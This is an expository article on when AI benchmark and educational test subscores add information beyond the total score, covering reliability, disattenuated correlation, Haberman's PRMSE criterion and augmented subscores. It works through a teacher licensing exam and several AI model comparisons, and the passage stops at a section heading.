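# When Capability and Safety Subscores Tell You More Than the Total Score

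## Subscores, totals and measurement error

A benchmark is a set of tasks, called items, that developers and outside evaluators use to measure and compare AI models. The total score counts every item, while a subscore counts only the items that belong to one skill, subject or kind of harm. A model's subscores together make up its skill profile. Readers tend to treat a profile as a list of strengths and weaknesses. For example, a company choosing a coding assistant looks at the coding subscore, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks looks at the cybersecurity subscore. Schools and licensing boards have read test results this way for decades, and psychometrics, the statistical study of tests, has tools for checking whether such readings are justified.

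Suppose two models take a test of 40 questions, 20 in mathematics and 20 in coding, and both get 28 right. Model A gets 15 (75%) in mathematics and 13 (65%) in coding, and Model B has the reverse. On a published chart, Model A would look better suited to mathematics and Model B to coding. Would the gap reappear if both models took 40 new questions of the same kind?

Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a total of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A different choice of tests reverses the totals. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 on the company's general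 index and three points behind, 67 to 70, on its index of coding agents. The two evaluators therefore agree that Astra trails in software but disagree about which model is better overall.

### True score, error and reliability

In classical test theory, an observed score is $X = T + E$. The true score $T$ is the average score a test-taker would get over many equivalent versions of the test, and the error $E$ is the difference between the observed score and that average. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, warn against reading $T as the test-taker's real underlying ability. The evaluator decides which versions count as equivalent, and a different decision gives a different true score. True scores can also be stable on a mathematics test that relies heavily on reading skill, even though they partly reflect how well the test-taker reads.

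If a pool of models answers the 20 mathematics questions and their scores have a standard deviation of 4 questions, the variance is 16. If differences in true scores account for 12 of that 16 and error for the other 4, then reliability, the share of variance due to true scores, is 12/16 = 0.75. The error has a standard deviation of 2 questions, which psychometricians call the standard error of measurement. Subtracting one model's score from another's combines both errors, so the error of the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}$, about 2.8 questions. Models A and B differ by only 2 questions, and two models with identical true scores would differ by at least that much nearly half the time.

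Nobody observes $T$, so evaluators have to estimate reliability from scores. The direct way is to write a parallel form, a second set of 20 questions of the same kind and difficulty, give it to the same models and correlate the two sets of scores. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 1 meaning that two scores rise and fall in perfect step.) In the example it would come to 0.75. Cronbach's alpha gets by with a single sitting:

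$$\alpha = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\text{sum of the item variances}}{\text{variance of the score}}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of items. If the variances of the 20 single questions sum to 4.6, alpha is (20/19)(1 − 4.6/16) = 0.75. The formula works because items that rise and fall together make the variance of the score much larger than the sum of their own variances. Revelle and Condon, in *Reliability from α to ω*, describe alpha as the average reliability over the ways of splitting a test in half. But a single sitting can't show errors that change from one sitting to the next. Lee and Harris note that alpha is likely to be too high where such errors matter.

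### Test length and correlation

Longer tests are more reliable, because errors on separate items partly cancel. If an evaluator makes a test $k$ times as long with items of the same quality, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the new reliability:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Tripling the mathematics section to 60 questions would raise its reliability from 0.75 to 0.90. Cutting it to five would lower it to 0.43.

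Error also weakens correlations. Let the coding section have the same variance and reliability as the mathematics section, and let the two subscores correlate at 0.60. Part of the distance from 0.60 to 1 is noise. The disattenuated correlation removes it by dividing by the square roots of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}} = \frac{0.60}{\sqrt{0.75\times0.75}} = 0.80$$

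The true scores in mathematics and coding therefore move together more closely than the observed scores do. With shorter sections the raw figure would mislead more badly, although nothing about the models had changed:

| Questions per subscore | Reliability | Raw correlation | Disattenuated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
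| 60 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) gives data from a fifth-grade assessment with a 55-item subscore for the meaning of words and phrases and an 18-item subscore for comprehension. The subscores correlate at 0.65, but correcting for their reliabilities (0.85 and 0.59) raises the correlation to 0.92, so they seem less likely to measure two separate skills. When subscores are very unreliable, the corrected estimate can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. Sinharay and colleagues treat such an estimate as a sign that the subscores add nothing to the total.

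### Factor analysis and item response theory

When there are more than two subscores, factor analysis can summarize the many correlations between them. It looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that could produce those correlations. A score's loading measures how closely it is related to a factor. A quick check uses the eigenvalues of the correlation table, which measure how much of the variation each successive dimension accounts for and add up to the number of scores. For the two subscores above, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so a single dimension accounts for 80% of the variation. On a basic skills test with six reported subscores, Sinharay and colleagues report a largest eigenvalue of 4.3 and five others below 0.5, so the six subscores measure roughly the same thing. When all the scores load on the same factor, researchers call it a general factor.

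Item response theory (IRT) predicts whether a test-taker passes an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties, such as difficulty. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* documents a close relative that treats whole benchmarks as if they were items:

$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

The slope $\alpha_b$ (unrelated to Cronbach's alpha) sets how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with a model's capability, $C_m$, and $D_b$ stands for how difficult the benchmark is. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. For a mathematics subscore, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates $C_m$ from mathematics benchmarks alone. Astra's mathematics subscore of 170 therefore means its mathematics results look like those of a model with a general index of 170.

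Most AI evaluations use a cruder method, averaging right and wrong answers. *Position* (2025) points out that this amounts to classical test theory with the assumption that every question is equally informative. IRT drops that assumption. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapts both alpha and IRT to flag faulty benchmark questions. Multidimensional versions of IRT estimate several abilities for each test-taker. If such a version fits the answers no better than a single-ability model does, the case for separate subscores is weak.

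### AI models as test-takers

Reliability depends on both the test and the pool of models. Suppose an evaluator drops the weaker models from the 20-question example, and the variance of true scores falls from 12 in the full pool to 1 in the remaining frontier group. The questions and the error variance of 4 are unchanged, but reliability falls from 0.75 to 0.20. This happens in practice. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that real differences between AI systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in benchmark scores on three of four item sets when the pool was limited to ten current frontier models. The standard error of measurement is much less sensitive to the pool, so both figures are useful.

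Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines reliability as consistency across testing occasions, test editions and raters. For an AI model, the occasions are repeated runs, the editions are different sets of items, and the rater is the program, person or model that does the scoring.

The choice of items is often the largest source of error. *Beyond Gain* (2026) tested AI agents with and without "skills", packages that help an agent with a type of task. Across 124 skills, the measure of how well the agent did without the skill had a reliability of only 0.41 when a second task for the same skill served as the parallel form. Repeated runs of the same task had reliabilities of 0.80 or more. People's scores on practical tasks also depend heavily on which tasks they happen to get, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026).

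Repeated runs differ because a language model usually draws each next word at random from a probability distribution. Evaluators can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely word (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*), but the prompt's wording still affects the results. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) varied the wording of questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Four models had accuracies within 2.8 points of each other, but the shares of questions they got right consistently across wordings differed by up to 11.1 points. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that agreement between runs under one prompt applies only to that prompt.

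Scoring adds error wherever a language model acts as the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small and by now old OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times, and 23% to 42% of the variance in scores was measurement error. Noise of this sort averages out over repeated scoring. A judge's steady leaning towards particular systems does not. Anand shows that with a single judge, however many items the test has, reliability cannot exceed

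$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of real differences between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ the variance from judges' leanings. On MT-Bench, a benchmark with 80 items, this ceiling was 0.80 when Anand drew on six current models as judges and 0.60 with three more, one of them deliberately weak. The Spearman-Brown formula would forecast steady gains from extra items that never arrive. Asking judges to pick the better of two answers lifted the ceiling to 0.99, but systems then won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first.

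Alpha cannot reveal any of this. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that with one judge and one prompt, the scorer never varies, so the data contain no information about the scorer's error. Alpha also cannot detect leaked test questions. A model that memorised the answers in training will repeat its inflated score on every run, so we should expect high reliability.

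### Three uses of a profile

How much error a reader can tolerate depends on the decision. People who compare models on one skill need the models in the right order, so the relevant figure is the subscore's reliability within the pool of models. Unusually hard questions have little effect on that order if they lower every model's score by the same amount.

Finding one model's weak spots is harder. Model A's 75% in mathematics and 65% in coding may only mean that the coding questions were harder, so the two subscores must first be put on a common scale. Epoch AI does this using the performance of other models. Even then, subtracting one noisy subscore from the other largely cancels the true scores but not the errors. In the running example, the true difference between mathematics and coding has a variance of 12 + 12 − 2 × 9.6 = 4.8, where 9.6 is the covariance of the two subscores, and the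 error variances add up to 8. The reliability of the difference is therefore 4.8/12.8, or about 0.38, compared with 0.75 for each subscore alone.

A gap between a subscore and the total is less likely to be measurement error if it recurs across models or tests. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were stronger in software than their totals suggest across most generations, which is unlikely to be chance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call GPT-6.2 Astra the overall leader on their benchmark but "bad" at software engineering. GDPx has only 206 tasks in 11 domains, or about 19 per domain on average, so this verdict would be weak evidence by itself. Lee's finding of a similar gap in GPT-6 Astra on other tests makes it somewhat more credible.

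Checking one ability against a fixed threshold is a different problem again, because it doesn't involve comparing models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. If every later model did the same, ExploitBench would have no reliability for ranking them, because their scores would be identical, but it would still show that each of them can do the tasks. How clearly a model passes or fails depends on the distance between its score and the threshold, relative to the measurement error. If the threshold in the 20-question example were 16, Model A's 15 in mathematics would be too close to classify, while a score of 8 would be four standard errors short. According to *Beyond Gain*, on a scale from 0 to 1, a case 0.2 away from the threshold takes about four tasks to classify, and a case 0.3 away takes at most two.

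### Two ways for a subscore to fail

A subscore can be too noisy, usually because it has too few items. Adding items usually fixes this, within the limits that the scorer sets. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks to publish a domain score. That is a low bar, so its 90% intervals for these scores deserve as much attention as the scores.

A subscore can also repeat the information in the total. If models that are good at mathematics are nearly always good at coding, a coding subscore mostly reflects general ability, and a longer coding section only measures that ability more precisely. AI benchmarks run some risk of this. Across 15 of them, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, though including both old and new models raises such correlations.

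Measurement error weakens the correlations between short subscores even when they measure the same skill, so a weak correlation is easily mistaken for proof of separate skills. In 2008 Shelby Haberman, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, combined measurement error and overlap between subscores in one criterion, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). It shows whether the subscore or the total better predicts the true subscore.

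## Testing a subscore on a teacher licensing exam

The Educational Testing Service's Elementary Education: Content Knowledge test is a licensing exam for prospective elementary school teachers. It has 30 multiple-choice questions in each of four subjects: language arts, mathematics, social studies and science. Candidates get a total score and their points in each subject. Sinharay and colleagues show a report for an imaginary candidate, Mary D. Poppins, whose points match a real candidate's. She got 29 in language arts, 12 in mathematics, 17 in social studies and 17 in science, or 75 in all.

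Her total is close to the average of 78.6, but her mathematics subscore of 12 is well below the average of 19.4. The middle half of candidates scored between 15 and 24 in mathematics, so most readers of her score report would tell her to study mathematics. That is good advice if her true mathematics score is also low. Haberman therefore asked which available score best predicts the true mathematics score. Her total may predict it better than her subscore does, because the total is based on four times as many questions and candidates who do well in the other subjects tend to do well in mathematics too.

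### Measuring the quality of a prediction

Let $s$ be a candidate's observed mathematics subscore and $s_t$ the true one, and let $x$ and $x_t$ be the observed and true totals. Someone who knows nothing about a candidate can do no better than guess the group average. The mean squared error of that guess is the variance of the true scores, $\mathrm{Var}(s_t)$. An estimate $e$ that uses the candidate's results should have a smaller error, and the PRMSE expresses the improvement as a proportion:

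$$\text{PRMSE}(e)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_t)-\text{MSE}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(s_t)}$$

A PRMSE of 0 means the estimate is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is always right. The exam's published coefficients imply that true mathematics scores have a standard deviation of about 5.2 questions, so a guess at the average is typically off by that much. An estimate with a PRMSE of 0.75 would have a quarter of the squared error, so it would typically be off by half as much, or about 2.6 questions.

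In *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2008), Haberman considers estimates that start from the group average and add a fixed fraction of the candidate's distance from the average on some score $y$. The fraction that minimises the squared error is $\mathrm{Cov}(s_t,y)/\mathrm{Var}(y)$, the ordinary regression slope. With that slope, the PRMSE equals the squared correlation between $y$ and the true subscore:

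$$\text{PRMSE}(y)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_t,y)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(s_t)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

### Predicting from the subscore

The observed subscore is the true subscore plus an error that is uncorrelated with it. Its covariance with the true subscore is therefore just $\mathrm{Var}(s_t)$, and the formula shrinks to

$$\text{PRMSE}(s)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_t)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(s_t)\,\mathrm{Var}(s)}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

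This is the definition of reliability. The slope is also the reliability, which is 0.85 for mathematics on this exam. Poppins's estimate is

$$19.4+0.85\,(12-19.4)=13.1$$

The estimate is a little higher than her 12 points because candidates with very low scores have had some bad luck on average. Psychometricians call this adjustment Kelley's formula. It moves the estimate closer to the average when the subscore is less reliable.

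### Predicting from the total

The total contains errors from all 120 questions, but none of these errors is correlated with true scores. So the covariance of $s_t$ with the observed total equals its covariance with the true total. Multiplying and dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(x_t)$ splits the PRMSE into two familiar quantities:

$$\text{PRMSE}(x)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_t,x_t)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(s_t)\,\mathrm{Var}(x_t)}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=\rho^2(s_t,x_t)\times\rho^2(x_t,x)$$

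The squared correlation between the true subscore and the true total measures how much the two overlap, and $\rho^2(x_t,x)$ is the reliability of the total. A total can therefore predict the true subscore poorly because it mostly measures other things, or because it is noisy. Noise is seldom the problem, since the total draws on every item on the test. Here the total's reliability is 0.91, the squared correlation for mathematics is about 0.84, and their product is 0.76.

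With a slope of 0.31, the total gives Poppins an estimated true mathematics score of

$$19.4+0.31\,(75-78.6)=18.3$$

Every other candidate with 75 points would get the same 18.3, however they earned those points. The typical error is about 2.6 questions with this method and 2.0 with the subscore.

### Three of the four subjects fail

By Haberman's criterion, a subscore has added value if its reliability is greater than the PRMSE of the total. Sinharay and colleagues give the figures for all four subjects:

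| Subject | Average (of 30) | PRMSE of the subscore (its reliability) | PRMSE of the total | Added value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 25.0 | 0.71 | 0.72 | No |
| Mathematics | 19.4 | 0.85 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Social studies | 17.0 | 0.67 | 0.74 | No |
| Science | 17.2 | 0.72 | 0.79 | No |

Language arts is the subject least correlated with the total. Dividing the total's PRMSE by its reliability of 0.91 gives the squared correlation of each true subscore with the true total: 0.79 for language arts, 0.81 for social studies, 0.84 for mathematics and 0.87 for science. These figures don't support the conclusion that mathematics is the odd subject out and the other three measure much the same thing. Mathematics passes because its 30 questions measure more reliably, probably in part because candidates differ more in that subject. The middle half of candidates spans nine points in mathematics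 but only four in language arts, where the questions were easy and most candidates got nearly all of them right.

The criterion depends only on differences between candidates. Both estimates start from the group average, so a weakness that all candidates share cannot help a subscore meet the criterion.

It also leaves open whether Poppins is worse at mathematics than expected from her total. Haberman examined the gap between a true subscore and the value predicted from the true total. Sinharay and colleagues report that estimates of this gap are likely to have low reliability on existing educational tests.

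### Calculating the overlap from published figures

Test documentation seldom gives the correlation between a true subscore and the true total, but an evaluator can calculate it from standard deviations, reliabilities and the correlations between subscores. Sinharay and colleagues do so for the fifth-grade assessment of word meaning and comprehension.

The variance of a true subscore is the observed variance times the reliability. For comprehension this is 2.05² × 0.59 = 2.48. The covariance between the two true subscores is the same as between the observed ones, 0.65 × 6.65 × 2.05 = 8.86, because the errors are unrelated. Adding the two numbers gives the covariance of true comprehension with the true total, 11.34. The true total has a variance of 57.55, so the squared correlation is

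$$\frac{11.34^2}{2.48\times57.55}=0.90$$

Multiplying by the total's reliability of 0.87 gives a PRMSE of 0.78, far above the comprehension subscore's reliability of 0.59.

The word-meaning subscore also fails, with 0.85 against 0.87 for the total score, even though 55 questions is long for a subscore. Its questions make up most of the total, and the squared correlation between the true subscore and the true total score is 0.997. The 18 comprehension questions work almost like extra word-meaning questions, so including them slightly improves the prediction.

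### How reliable a subscore has to be

A test with $k$ equally long subscores shows more clearly what it takes to pass. Suppose every subscore has an observed variance of 1 and a reliability of $a$, and every pair has a disattenuated correlation of $r$. Each true subscore then has a variance of $a$, and each pair has a covariance of $ar$. A true subscore's covariance with the total is its own variance plus its covariance with the other $k-1$ subscores:

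$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_t,x)=a+(k-1)ar=a\,(1+(k-1)r)$$

The variance of the total adds up the $k$ observed variances and the $k(k-1)$ covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=k+k(k-1)ar=k\,(1+(k-1)ar)$$

Putting both into the general formula gives

$$\text{PRMSE}(x)=\frac{a\,(1+(k-1)r)^2}{k\,(1+(k-1)ar)}$$

The subscore has added value if $a$ is larger than this. Solving for $a$ gives the break-even reliability:

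$$a^*=\frac{(1+(k-1)r)^2/k-1}{(k-1)r}=r-\frac{(1-r)^2}{kr}$$

The form on the right is easier to remember. When subscores are closely related, the fraction is tiny, so a subscore's reliability has to be about as high as its disattenuated correlation with the other subscores. With four subscores, a correlation of 0.9 requires a reliability of about 0.90, and a correlation of 0.7 requires about 0.67. The last column of the table assumes, as in the earlier example, that 20 questions give a reliability of 0.75.

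| Disattenuated correlation | Break-even, 2 subscores | Break-even, 4 subscores | Break-even, 10 subscores | Approximate questions per subscore, with 4 subscores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 13 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 25 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 58 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 125 |

Raising the correlation from 0.80 to 0.90 more than doubles the number of questions needed, and raising it to 0.95 doubles that number again. The number of subscores hardly matters at high correlations.

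The two AI models that answered 20 mathematics and 20 coding questions came from a pool where each subscore had a reliability of 0.75 and the disattenuated correlation was 0.80. The total's PRMSE is then 0.75 × 1.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.76, slightly above each subscore's 0.75, so both subscores narrowly fail. The break-even reliability is 0.775, which would take about 23 questions per subject. Someone ranking the models in that pool on mathematics would do slightly better, on average, using their total scores than their mathematics subscores.

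A subscore can pass the criterion and still be unreliable. If two subscores have a disattenuated correlation below about 0.41, the break-even reliability falls to zero and even a nearly random subscore passes. Brennan (2011) points out in *Utility Indexes for Decisions about Subscores* that in such extreme cases neither the subscore nor the total may be adequate. An evaluator should therefore check a subscore's reliability as well as whether it passes the criterion.

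### Augmented subscores

So far each estimate has used either the subscore or the total. An augmented subscore uses both. Haberman's version is a weighted average:

$$\bar s+w_s(s-\bar s)+w_x(x-\bar x)$$

The weights are the ones that minimise the squared error, and they depend on the same reliabilities, standard deviations and correlations as before. For mathematics on the teaching exam they are 0.62 and 0.11, so Poppins's estimate is

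$$19.4+0.62\,(12-19.4)+0.11\,(75-78.6)=14.42$$

Taking account of her total raises her mathematics estimate from 13.1 to 14.4, even though the total is below average, because the weight on her mathematics result drops from 0.85 to 0.62. Her total is only slightly below average, which makes it more likely that part of her poor mathematics result was bad luck. The new estimate is still five questions below the mathematics average, and the typical error of such estimates is about 1.9 questions, so her weakness in mathematics is probably real.

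Howard Wainer and colleagues had earlier proposed a more general version, which gives every other subscore its own weight. If mathematics correlates more closely with science than with language arts, the science subscore gets more weight in the mathematics estimate. On this exam, the separate weights make almost no difference. The PRMSEs of Haberman's weighted averages are 0.80, 0.87, 0.79 and 0.83, in the order of the table above, and the more general version raises only the social studies figure, from 0.79 to 0.80.

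In all four subjects, augmentation therefore does better than either the subscore or the total alone. In science, the subscore has a PRMSE of 0.72, the total has 0.79, and the two together have 0.83. The science questions evidently contain some information about science that the total misses, even though the science subscore fails Haberman's criterion. The criterion compares the subscore with the total, so a subscore can fail it and still improve a prediction that already uses the total.

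In *Comparison of Subscores Based on Classical Test Theory Methods*, Puhan, Sinharay and colleagues (2008) also found that estimates based on both scores were the most trustworthy. Sinharay and colleagues suggest that a gain of 0.01 may be enough to justify the extra complication where the subscores decide who gets a licence, but that larger gains may be necessary for identifying strengths and weaknesses.

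Some people object that an augmented mathematics score partly depends on answers about science and social studies. Sinharay and colleagues compare it to car insurance premiums, which reflect education and marital status as well as driving record because they help predict future driving. This comparison justifies using augmented scores for prediction, but a candidate who fails mathematics because of a science answer has a reasonable complaint. Researchers also disagree about whether augmented subscores are valid measures of the skill they are named after.

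Brennan raises the more technical problem that all estimates of this kind are biased for individuals, because they move high scorers down and low scorers up. If Poppins's true scores were 12 in mathematics and 75 in total, her augmented mathematics estimates would average 14.42 rather than 12, however many equivalent exams she took. In exchange for this bias, the estimates have smaller errors across the whole group.

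That trade-off makes sense for estimating most test-takers' abilities accurately, but less sense for finding exceptions. If an AI model were mediocre overall but unusually good at cyberattacks, augmentation would lower its estimated cyberattack ability towards the level expected from its total score. A regulator checking for dangerous abilities should want to see the raw subscore too.

### A shortcut

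Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a quick approximation. They divide the PRMSE of the subscore by the PRMSE of the total and call the result the value added ratio. A subscore has added value if the ratio is above 1. From a large simulation, they estimated that

$$\text{value added ratio}\approx1.15+0.51\,r_1-0.67\,r_2$$

Here $r_1$ is the subscore's reliability and $r_2$ is its disattenuated correlation with the rest of the test. One subscore on a medical residents' exam has a reliability of 0.59 and a correlation of 0.82 with the rest. The equation gives 1.15 + 0.30 − 0.55 = 0.90, and Haberman's full method gives 0.59/0.68 = 0.87, so the subscore fails by both methods.

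Feinberg and Wainer tried the equation on 12 subscores from this exam and a public health exam, and report that it led to the same decision as Haberman's method every time. But they round the ratios to one decimal place. To two decimals, the equation gives 0.99 and 0.98 for two public health subscores whose ratios under the full method are 1.05 and 1.03. The equation is good for screening out subscores that are clearly not worth reporting, but a ratio near 1 needs the full calculation.

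### The total as a longer subscore

Brennan reaches the same decisions as Haberman without estimating anyone's true score. His utility index $U$ is the squared correlation between the true subscore and the observed total, which is exactly Haberman's PRMSE for the total. He then converts the comparison into test length, using the Spearman-Brown formula. If $\rho$ is the subscore's reliability, the relative utility is

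$$\tilde U=\frac{U/(1-U)}{\rho/(1-\rho)}$$

To predict the true science subscore as well as the total score does, the science section of the teaching exam would have to be (0.79/0.21)/(0.72/0.28) = 1.46 times as long, or about 44 questions instead of 30. The same calculation gives about 42 questions for social studies, 32 for language arts and 17 for mathematics. Anyone who has to pay for writing new questions will probably find these numbers easier to use than a PRMSE.

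Brennan applies the index to figures that Haberman published for the SAT, the US college admissions test, as it was before March 2005. The verbal section had 78 questions, divided into critical reading, analogies and sentence completion. Using the whole verbal score was as good as making critical reading 54% longer, analogies 135% longer and sentence completion 107% longer, so none of the three passed. The verbal score easily passed when compared with the combined verbal and mathematics total, with a PRMSE of 0.91 against 0.85 for the total.

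When a subscore fails, Brennan is wary of reporting the rescaled total in its place. If two subscores fail and the total replaces both, the test-takers rank in exactly the same order on each, and a reader could mistake this for two separate findings. He thinks it may be best to report nothing for that skill. If the subscore is fairly reliable, another option is to report it anyway, because it at least contains no unrelated material.

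### Better model fit is not added value

A model with several factors can fit the answers better than a one-factor model even when no subscore passes Haberman's criterion. *Polish translation and validation of the student satisfaction and self-confidence in learning* analysed questionnaire answers from 827 healthcare students. A model with separate factors for satisfaction and self-confidence fitted best. Yet both subscores had a reliability of 0.71, while the total had PRMSEs of 0.80 for satisfaction and 0.90 for self-confidence. The two traits are distinguishable, but so closely related that the total predicts each trait better than that trait's subscore does.

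A bifactor model comes closer to what Haberman measures. In this model, every question can depend on a general factor and on one specific factor, such as mathematics, that is uncorrelated with the general one. Hierarchical omega is the share of a subscore's variance that comes from its specific factor. Some psychologists treat 0.50 as the minimum for interpreting a subscore.

*A Bifactor Approach to Dimensionality Assessment* (Dueber, 2020) compared this index with the value added ratio for 420,000 simulated subscores. The minimum of 0.50 was much stricter than Haberman's criterion. For a subscore with a reliability of 0.75, a specific share of about 0.15 was typically enough for a ratio of 1. Less reliable subscores needed a larger share. Of the subscores with added value, 98% met these cutoffs, but so did about 15% of those without it, so the cutoffs can't fully replace the direct comparison.

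### Close calls

The language arts subscore on the teaching exam failed Haberman's test because its PRMSE was 0.71, compared with 0.72 for the total score. Both numbers are estimates from a sample of candidates, but Haberman's method treats them as exact, a limitation that *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) also notes. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to use standard statistical tests to check whether such a difference could be due to chance. According to Dueber, Richard Feinberg and Daniel Jurich recommend reporting a subscore only if its PRMSE is at least 10% higher than the total's. The mathematics subscore, at 12% higher, would still qualify.

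Several thousand people took the teaching exam, so its reliability estimates are fairly precise. Pools of AI models are often much smaller. With 40 test-takers and 30 questions, a reliability estimate near 0.71 has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so a difference of 0.01 between the subscore and the total would be no reason to prefer either.

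## How often subscores in educational tests pass

The teaching exam had one passing subscore out of four, which is better than most tests. In *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, Sinharay (2010) applied Haberman's criterion to 25 tests in use and found that 16 had no subscore with added value. Several of those 16 report subscores to candidates anyway. The other nine tests averaged at least 24 items per subscore, but even so, only some of their subscores passed.

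In *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest*, a report for the exam board Cambridge Assessment, Benton (2012) reports that 16 of 94 subscores (17%) passed. The subtests were worth between 11 and 69 marks, and none worth fewer than 20 passed. These figures are probably a finer breakdown of the data in Sinharay's survey, since they also cover 25 tests and come straight after a reference to it. *A Survey to Explore the Conditions under Which Subscores Have Added Value*, a newer survey by Sinharay and Feinberg (2024), covers 36 testing programs. In *Book Review*, a review of the book that contains the newer survey, Edwards (2025) reports that fewer than one in four of its subscores were useful.

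Sinharay helped produce all these figures, but other researchers have reached similar results by other methods. Sinharay and colleagues list several, including a factor analysis of Delaware's eighth-grade mathematics test that found a single factor and a study of the P-ACT+ exam that found little added value in its English and mathematics subscores.

Sinharay also simulated tests and found that a subscore needed roughly 20 items and a disattenuated correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 to pass. A subscore can meet both conditions and still fail. With four subscores that correlate at 0.85, the break-even reliability is 0.84. Twenty questions like those in the earlier examples have a reliability of 0.75, which is enough only if the correlation is below about 0.77. The number of items is also only a rough guide to reliability. Meijer, Boevé and colleagues (2018), in *Corrigendum*,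 cite a case from Sinharay's work where subtests with an average of 19 items had an average reliability of 0.38. Augmented subscores passed more often than plain ones.

Benton applied these conditions to school science in England. In June 2012, 17,786 pupils took separate 60-mark papers in biology, chemistry and physics. The reliabilities of the papers and the correlations between pupils' true scores in the three sciences were all about 0.9. At those values, a science subscore becomes a better guide than the total only at about 60 marks, the length of a whole paper. Benton then considered a more favourable case, a 180-mark exam with skills that correlate at only 0.8. Each skill would still need about 30 marks, so the exam could support at most six subscores. Benton regards 30 as a bare minimum and thinks 50 or 60 may be necessary in practice.

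### An experiment with ten questions per subject

Many score reports use much shorter subscores than that. Sinharay and colleagues mention a state test with seven five-item subscores. To see how far short subscores can be trusted, they split the teaching exam into smaller exams and checked whether candidates' strengths and weaknesses stayed the same across them.

The 30 mathematics questions were ranked by difficulty and split among three forms. Form A got the questions ranked 1, 6, 7, 12, 13 and so on, Form B got 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 and so on, and Form C got the rest, so each form had a similar mix of easy and hard questions. The science questions were split the same way, which gave each form ten questions per subject. Every candidate had taken all three forms. The subscores had reliabilities between 0.46 and 0.60.

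On Form A, 6,035 candidates scored 4 or lower in science, which put them at or below the first quartile. A teacher with only this result would probably give them extra science lessons. But 34% of them scored above the first quartile in science on Form B, and 49% did on Form C. Of the candidates who looked weak in mathematics on Form A, 30% scored above the first quartile in mathematics on Form B, and 35% did on Form C.

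The researchers then picked out the 384 candidates who had scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science on Form A, which made them look strong in one subject and weak in the other. On Form B, 262 of them (68%) again scored higher in mathematics, 63 had equal scores and 59 scored higher in science. The share who scored higher in mathematics was also 68% on Form C.

Even 68% overstates how trustworthy the profile was, because the mathematics questions were easier. The average candidate scored 6.5 in mathematics and 5.7 in science, so many people with no special strength in mathematics would also have scored higher in it. In the published cross-tabulation, the 384 candidates had a four-point lead in mathematics on Form A. On Form B they averaged about 7.2 in mathematics and 5.6 in science, a lead of 1.6 points. Their lead was 3.2 points larger than the average candidate's on Form A, but only about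 0.8 points larger on Form B, a quarter as much. Only 35 of the 384 again scored at least 8 in mathematics and at most 4 in science.

A second group had the opposite profile, with 5 in mathematics and 7 in science on Form A. Of these 373 candidates, 49% scored higher in science than in mathematics on Form B, and 50% did on Form C.

The experiment also allows a check of Haberman's criterion without estimating true scores. The science subscore on Form A correlated at 0.42 with the ten-question science subscore on Form B, but at 0.50 with the Form B total, which combined those ten questions with ten about mathematics. Errors on Form A are unrelated to anything on Form B, so the Form B score that correlates better with Form A science, in this case the total, is also the better guide to true science ability.

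### Why most tests have so little to divide

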